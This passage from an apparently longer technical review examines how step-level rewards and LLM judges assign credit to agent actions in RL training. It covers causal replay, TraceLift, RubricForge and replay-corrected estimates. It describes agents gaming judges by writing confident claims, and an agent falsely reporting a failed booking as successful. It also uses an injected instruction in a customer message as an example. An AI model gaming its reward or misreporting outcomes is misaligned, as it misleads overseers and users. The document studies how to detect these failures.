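He and colleagues set out the conditions under which replay measures a causal effect, for agents that search a code repository for the files a repair must change. The difficulty of a task affects both what an agent does and whether it succeeds. If agents run more searches on hard tasks, a comparison between different attempts could make searching look harmful. Replay avoids this by comparing runs that share the same history. Once the history is fixed, only the random sampling of the model's output decides which action comes next, so the choice works like a coin toss in a clinical trial. In symbols,

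E[Y | history, do(a)] = E[Y | history, a]

where Y is the outcome. The left side is the average outcome if a researcher makes the agent take action a, and the right side is the average over reruns in which the agent happens to choose it.

The equation depends on four conditions:

- The agent's situation must follow entirely from the task and the recorded history. This fails if the agent's software shortens its context and drops something that influenced the action.
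- The randomness in the model's sampling must be independent of the task's difficulty and of the environment. A researcher can't check this from the records.
- The environment must give the same result when the agent repeats an action in the same situation.
- The policy must have some chance of choosing the action. Otherwise there are no reruns from which to compute the right side.

He and colleagues ran 100 recorded actions three more times each and got identical results every time, and the software never shortened the context. Getting the agent to choose a different action was harder. At 5 of the 10 points they checked, it chose the same action in every rerun. When this happens, they substitute another action, execute it and insert its real output into the history. Zhang instead leaves out steps with too few alternatives. Substitution lets researchers measure more steps, but the result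 may concern an action that this agent would almost never take.

They also define the effect slightly differently, as the change in expected outcome from one point of the attempt to the next. These changes add up exactly to the difference between the final result and the outcome expected at the start. If the chance of success is 0.50 at the start, 0.50 after the first step, 0.90 after the second and 1 at the end, the changes are 0, 0.40 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50. Part of a change may be due to the environment's response rather than the agent's action. He and colleagues separate the two in their theory because bad choices call for better planning, while bad responses call for better tools.

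In their experiment, the outcome was the share of the correct files that the agent found. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, had found every correct file in 94% of the 499 tasks, so a pass-or-fail outcome would have left little room for any step to make a difference. They estimated 190 effects, one at each of five points in 38 attempts, which took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours. Before correction for multiple tests, 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and after correction none were.

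He and colleagues attribute the problem to where the uncertainty lies. Some tasks gave varied results wherever they restarted the agent, and others gave the same result every time. Which task the agent was doing explained 64% of the differences in variability between restart points, against about 20% expected by chance, while the type of tool explained none of them. They conclude that more reruns alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

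That conclusion is only partly convincing. There may be no effect to find in tasks that always end the same way, but where results vary, more reruns would narrow the estimates. At the reported average variance of 0.034, with eight runs on each side of a comparison, a difference would have to reach roughly 0.18 to be significant even before correction. Halving that threshold would take 32 runs on each side. The experiment's five points were also evenly spaced over attempts of about 20 steps, so each estimate covers several steps, and a helpful step could cancel out a harmful one. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that anyone can identify the decisive step in a single attempt with little compute, but it doesn't show that steps rarely matter.

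A single action can matter a great deal. Canale and Soulis gave a strong model the full record of a failed attempt and let it replace one action. Over 62 failures, the best-performing model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo did. These failures were unusually stable, and the model chose its replacements with hindsight. Zhang's alternatives, by contrast, come from the agent itself. If a weak agent's alternatives are as bad as its original action, the replay contrast is zero even where a better action would have saved the attempt.

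### Testing replay on known effects

A systematic error in the method can make two banks agree on a wrong result. Shah checks for such errors by testing *Causal Agent Replay* on small artificial processes whose true effects are known.

Shah's method differs from Zhang's in what it compares. It restores the history, lets the policy choose again at the step, and compares the new results with the recorded one. The policy can choose the original action again, and if it does so 90% of the time, most of the step's effect disappears from the average. Comparing with the recorded result also causes the problem described earlier, in which an irrelevant early step seems to matter.

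Shah's remedy is to look for the point of commitment, the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference to the outcome. Suppose the support agent that obeys an instruction planted in a customer's message avoids the wrongful refund in 60% of reruns that start from the order lookup, in 60% that start from the decision to refund, and in none that start later. The lookup and the decision have equal effects, and the rule selects the decision because it comes later. If there are too few reruns to detect the decision's effect, the rule may select the lookup instead.

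Shah's program identified the decisive middle step in an artificial three-step process, and new choices after that step had no significant effect on the outcome. In the process that fails only when two steps both go wrong, the program's estimated shares of the blame added up to 0.909, while the true total was 0.91.

These tests show that the calculations are right when the effects are large and no language model is involved. They provide little evidence about how many reruns it takes to detect a small effect in a real agent. The standard formula for comparing two success rates suggests that, for a single step, a researcher needs more than 400 runs on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 10% from one of 5%.

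## How can a training pipeline catch or reduce the failure?

A developer can look for the failure with the five checks below, which require very different amounts of resources. This routine combines separate tests with the arguments above and has not itself been tested.

### Five checks, cheapest first

The easiest check is to plot the judge's average score against success on held-out tasks, as measured by the outcome test alone. If the score keeps rising while success levels off or falls, that suggests the judge is rewarding steps that don't improve outcomes. The held-out set has to be large. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, one measurement has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a real decline of 4 points could easily be missed. The same logs can be used to count the GRPO groups that consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures. In those groups, the judge's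 scores alone determine which attempts training reinforces.

To tell whether the judge is helping, the developer needs a comparison run with the same amount of training and no judge, because the agent's success rate might have risen just as much without one. Chen and colleagues, whose dependency-based rewards appeared earlier, made this comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They took a 7-billion-parameter agent already trained with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation, and continued its training with step rewards. Its success rate rose from 84.3% to 88.5%, only 1.5 points higher than with continued GiGPO training alone. With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, the extra training explained the gain.

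The next check is to rephrase a few hundred of the agent's steps, keeping the tool calls and results unchanged, and score them again. The developer should compare any shift in score with the spread of scores inside a GRPO group, not with the judge's full scale. In a group of four successful attempts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.05 can change the advantage by about as much as success itself often does. The developer should also repeat the test during training, because the agent's style changes. A judge that passes can still reward correct steps that achieve nothing, such as repeated lookups.

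A developer can also score attempts from early and late in training with a second judge that uses a different model and a different scoring guide. If only the training judge's scores have risen, the agent has probably learned to exploit something specific to that judge. If both judges' scores have risen, the result is harder to interpret, because two language models may share a preference for tidy, confident text.

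Replaying a small sample of steps takes more compute, but it measures their effect on success. The developer could take 100 steps from 100 different attempts, half with high judge scores and half with low ones, and continue each attempt from that step eight times with the original action and eight times with each of four alternatives. At the speed of Haiyue Zhang's ALFWorld measurements, these 4,000 continuations would take about four hours. The results can show whether high-scoring steps help more on average, but they can't reliably rank individual steps. If success rates are near 50%, random variation in the continuations gives the difference between the two groups' averages a standard error of about 0.04, and real variation between steps adds to this. The sample should include both successful and failed attempts, because selecting by outcome can create or hide a link between how a step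 looks and what it does. Replay can't cover actions that are impossible to undo in a test environment, and it gives little information about steps where the agent almost always takes the same action.

The check that takes the most compute is to train the agent again with the judge's scores shuffled. If the agent improves just as much, the improvement didn't depend on which steps the judge preferred. The two runs need the same number and size of updates, or one may do better because it was trained more. TARL with GRPO uses only each attempt's total score, so shuffling scores within an attempt would change nothing, and the developer has to shuffle them between attempts. If a method rewards steps separately, shuffling within an attempt tests whether the judge chose the right steps.

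This check needs more than one pair of runs. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent eight times with each of their methods. Under ordinary training without replay, the agent's scores on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, had a standard deviation of 1.84 points between runs. With three runs on each side, the difference in mean scores would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the check could easily miss a true gain as large as TARL's 2.6 points. Each ordinary training run took about 120 hours of accelerator time.

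### Rewarding reasoning only when it helps

One way to repair the reward is to make the judge's score count only when a test shows a benefit. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, do this for mathematics and programming with a method called TraceLift. One model, the planner, writes the reasoning. Another model, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the answer or program. Training changes only the planner. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without any, estimated from three runs of each. A trained reward model gives the reasoning a quality score m between 0 and 1. The reward is

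R = 0.5 · success + 0.5 · m · u

where success is 1 if the executor's result passes and 0 otherwise. If q₀ is the executor's success rate without any reasoning, the average reward is

0.5 · q₀ + 0.5 · (1 + m) · u

All attempts at the same problem share q₀, so GRPO's comparison removes it and, on average, ranks the attempts by (1 + m)·u. Polish therefore adds no reward when the uplift is zero. If the reasoning misleads the executor, a higher quality score increases the penalty. For example, with an uplift of −0.2, (1 + m)·u is −0.22 when m is 0.1 and −0.38 when m is 0.9.

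When reasoning helps the executor, the judge can still favour polish over usefulness. Well-written reasoning with an uplift of u = 0.25 and a quality score of m = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.475, while plainer reasoning with u = 0.40 and m = 0.1 gets 0.44. Three runs also give a noisy estimate of uplift. If the executor succeeds half the time with or without the reasoning, the measured uplift will still differ from zero in 69% of cases. These errors average out, but a high quality score makes each of them larger.

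Han and colleagues give the example of computing Fibonacci numbers. A plan that follows the usual recursive definition is mathematically correct but produces a program too slow for the stricter tests. The planner trained with TraceLift instead produced a plan for the executor to keep the last two numbers and update them in a loop. A judge that looked only at mathematical correctness could approve both plans.

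The table compares versions of the reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four programming benchmarks.

| Planner's training reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Success only | 52.28% |
| Success plus quality score, no uplift | 51.55% |
| Quality score times uplift, no success term | 52.69% |
| TraceLift with a prompted judge | 51.54% |
| TraceLift with the trained reward model | 54.89% |

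Adding the quality score without checking for uplift worked slightly worse than rewarding success alone. On HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks, that version solved 65.85% of tasks, while the untrained planner solved 68.90%. Across three models, full TraceLift beat success-only training by 2.0 to 2.6 points in programming and by 0.8 to 4.5 points in mathematics.

Some of the smaller differences may be chance. When Han and colleagues estimated uplift from five runs instead of three, the programming average fell from 54.89% to 53.18%. They suggest that the extra averaging smooths away useful contrasts between attempts. But averaging five runs gives a more accurate estimate of the same quantity, so ordinary variation between training runs seems at least as likely to explain the drop. If so, gaps of one or two points elsewhere in the table should also be read with caution.

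The prompted judge failed in a different way, by giving full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples. Han and colleagues prove what happens if a judge gives every attempt in a group the same score c. With q as the executor's success rate with the reasoning, the average reward becomes

0.5 · (1 + c) · q − 0.5 · c · q₀

The last term is the same for every attempt, and 1 + c only changes the scale, so a judge that gives everything the same score ranks attempts exactly as success rate alone would. The proof suggests that the prompted judge should have done about as well as success-only training. It did 0.74 points worse, perhaps by chance or because it gave a few samples different scores.

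A judge whose scores barely vary is riskier when training adds those scores to the outcome reward. In groups where every attempt succeeds, the outcome rewards are equal, so GRPO magnifies the small differences in the judge's scores.

TraceLift's reward model avoids this saturation because it was trained on sets of good and deliberately damaged reasoning about the same problem. In some of the damaged versions, long, generic filler replaced useful content. On held-out mathematics problems, the model scored the good reasoning above the filler in 99.3% of comparisons, although the filler averaged 235 words and the good reasoning about 50. The test used the same kinds of damage as the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would handle new tricks that a planner might learn.

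TraceLift scores a whole piece of reasoning, not an agent's individual steps. Applying the same method to each step would require running the agent onwards from that point, with and without the step. Han and colleagues measured the executor's success but did not test whether the reward model's scores match the effects of individual steps, as measured by replay.

### Predicting a step's contribution and checking some of the predictions

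Meng and colleagues reduce the number of replays needed by predicting each step's contribution and replaying only some steps. An earlier version of their paper, titled *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, called the method CVT-RL and reported that task success rose from 71.8% to 78.9% across several kinds of task. The rewritten paper calls its method PCCC-RL and has different main experiments, so the earlier figures shouldn't be read as results for the current method.

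The agent in these experiments answers questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking whether they support a claim. An attempt scores 1 only if the answer is right and the agent cites all the supporting passages. Each replay runs the chosen action and one alternative once each, and D, the difference between their final scores, is 1, 0 or −1.

A predictor trained on earlier replays first assigns each decision an estimated contribution d. The decision then has a known probability q of being replayed. If there is no replay, the estimate stays at d. If there is one, it becomes

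d + (D − d) / q

Suppose a decision's true contribution is 0.20, the prediction is 0.10 and q is 0.25. Three quarters of such decisions keep the estimate of 0.10. The others are replayed and get 0.10 + (0.20 − 0.10)/0.25 = 0.50 on average. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. A single replay can still produce an extreme estimate, such as 3.7 when D is 1. The method therefore replays decisions more often when the prediction is uncertain and an error would greatly affect the update.

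The pipeline has to choose the alternative action without looking at the action the agent took. If it compared poor actions with even worse alternatives, training would reinforce the poor actions. When the choice of alternative depends only on the history, the alternative's expected score is a baseline, which cancels out on average. This doesn't hold for Haiyue Zhang's replay contrast, because its alternatives must differ from the original action. The contrast is suitable for measuring a step, but using it directly as a reward would change how much weight training gives to different actions.

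Meng and colleagues checked their estimates in a small artificial environment where they could calculate the exact contribution of 2,000 decisions. The predictor alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.116, and replay reduced it to 0.067. This is direct evidence that the scores track contribution, and most proposed repairs have no such evidence. However, the environment is much simpler than a real search task.

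They then trained the question-answering agent. The table gives the percentage of questions with a correct answer and complete evidence, averaged over eight runs.

| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 51.83% | 31.03% |
| Step score trained on replays and used directly | 52.52% | 32.96% |
| C3, which also runs alternative continuations | 55.82% | 35.93% |
| Predictions corrected by replay | 56.71% | 36.82% |

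The step score trained on replays is in effect a process judge that learned from measured contributions. Training with this score had the same access to replay as the best method, but it beat training without replay by only 0.7 points on HotpotQA and 1.9 on MuSiQue. Teaching a judge to imitate replay results may therefore not be enough, and how training uses those results seems to matter a great deal.

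Meng and colleagues compared two ways of using the same replay records for a single update. The corrected estimates did better by 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, but both confidence intervals include zero. The researchers conclude that the benefit builds up over many updates, which fits the results but leaves the source of the benefit less certain.

The method used about 14% more computation than training without replay for the same number of generated tokens. It also lost its advantage at the largest compute budget Meng and colleagues compared on MuSiQue, where C3 and a version that replayed decisions uniformly both did better. Errors in the success test remain a problem, because replay measures contribution to whatever that test rewards. When 20% of the verifier's labels were wrong, the MuSiQue result fell to 30.21%, lower than training without replay achieved with correct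 labels.

### Crediting progress through a task's requirements

Chen and colleagues' rewards depend only on which task requirements a language model marks as met or broken at each step, so they need no replay. A repeated search that establishes nothing new earns no reward, however well the agent describes it. The neat list of mice in the shop would earn nothing unless listing them counted as a requirement.

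In ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 96.9% success, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO with the same training budget. A 7-billion-parameter agent improved only from 98.1% to 98.6%, because it had little room to improve. These figures come from single training runs, and repeated tests of the finished agents don't show how much results might vary between runs.

The design also needs to identify accurately which requirements depend on which. In one WebShop experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the real dependencies with a simple chain, so an early error reduced the credit for all later requirements, even unrelated ones. The success rate fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In ALFWorld, ignoring how later work depended on an uncorrected error reduced the smaller agent's success rate from 92.0% to 86.0%.

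An agent can still pursue the requirements at the expense of the task. In a question-answering experiment, the progress rewards alone eventually led the agent to keep searching without answering. A reward for committing to an answer, used alone, stopped it from searching. Only combining the two beat GiGPO, with 41.6% of held-out questions correct compared with 39.5%.

A step can also meet a requirement while barely changing the chance of success. Suppose the agent opens the correct order at step 4 but would otherwise have opened it at step 5 with no loss. Step 4 still gets credit for progress. Chen and colleagues mainly report task success and don't compare the step rewards with replay. They report that a smaller annotator's step rewards correlated at 0.81 with those of the larger model it learned from, close to the larger model's agreement with itself, 0.86. Annotators that agree this closely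 can still credit the same useless steps.

### Better criteria and more evidence for the judge

If a judge rewards confident summaries of failed work, the developer can show it examples and revise its scoring guide. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricForge, a method that automates this. The judge scores recorded attempts whose true outcomes are known. A language model then rewrites the guide based on the attempts the judge got wrong, and RubricForge keeps the version whose scores best match the outcomes on a separate set of attempts. The judge's weights don't change, and it doesn't see outcomes when it scores new attempts.

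A judge with a generic guide wrongly passed 9 of 52 failed τ-bench attempts (17.3%). With the new guide, it wrongly passed 6 (11.5%). That is a reduction of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. On WebShop, the number of wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

In one of the three failures that the judge caught only with the new guide, a flight-booking tool rejected the payment because the amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. With the generic guide, the judge accepted the confident ending. One criterion in the new guide was evidence that the agent had fulfilled the request, and removing it raised the number of wrongly passed failures from 6 to 7. But the new guide also rewards clear, relevant communication, so an attempt still gets some credit for how it reads.

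The evidence for an improvement is weak. All three τ-bench differences favour the new guide, but three cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.248). With either guide, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successful attempts. With the new guide it passed 8 attempts, 6 of which had failed, so a reward based on these verdicts would mostly reinforce failures. The same 7-billion-parameter model was both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might use the guide better. Quinn and colleagues scored whole attempts, did not train an agent on the scores and did not compare the scores with replay. A guide written from current failures may also miss those that appear later in training, so a pipeline would have to revise it with new outcomes as the agent changes.

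Even with a good guide, a judge can't see facts that are missing from the record. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather their own evidence before deciding, for instance by reading files, querying a database or running code again. In the shop, such a judge could look up the order and find that the exchange never happened. It could also have checked the invented subscription cancellation that Mohammadi's step-checking judge accepted.

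You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. The benchmarks mostly test which answer people would prefer, so they barely measure how well the judges find evidence in an agent's environment. To have a judge assess individual steps, the developer has to save the state after each one, because a judge that inspects the database only after the attempt also sees the effects of later steps.

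Checking the environment can't show a judge what would have happened without a step. A judge could confirm that every object on the agent's list is on the hall shelf and give the agent's inspection full marks, even though the agent had a 60% chance of finding the key with or without it.

### Asking the judge what would have happened otherwise

A developer can use the prompt to ask the judge whether the result would have changed if the agent had not taken the step. In its answer, the judge might point out that the agent never used the list of mice, which it would have good reason to rate highly if asked about quality.

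The judge still reads only one attempt, so it has to predict how the environment would have responded to a different step and what this particular agent would have done next. When the agent finds the key in the bathroom drawer, the effect of opening the drawer depends on whether the agent would have come back to it later if it had skipped it. The record of one attempt may contain no evidence about that.

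The wording of the question can also change the answer. "Removing" a step could mean leaving the agent one turn shorter or letting it choose a different action, and these may have different effects. Even when the answers are correct, two interchangeable steps can both go without credit, as with the two spare keys.

In Canale and Soulis's experiment, a model read the full record of a failed attempt and replaced one action, which often made the attempt succeed. This is some evidence that models can identify influential actions. But finding one useful replacement is easier than scoring every step, especially if few steps matter. Suppose 10 steps in 100 affect the outcome, and the judge marks 8 of these and 18 of the other 90 as affecting it. The judge is right about 80% of the steps in each group, but only 8 of the 26 steps it marks, or 31%, affect the outcome, so most of the steps that training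 rewards would have had no effect.

Training may also teach the agent to influence the judge's answer. If the judge tends to accept the agent's claim that a step was decisive, the agent can learn to write that each lookup "settles the matter". Removing such claims from the step and having the judge score it again would expose this. To check whether the judge's remaining answers are right, the developer would have to compare them with the results of replaying steps from the agent in training, including steps the judge rated unimportant.
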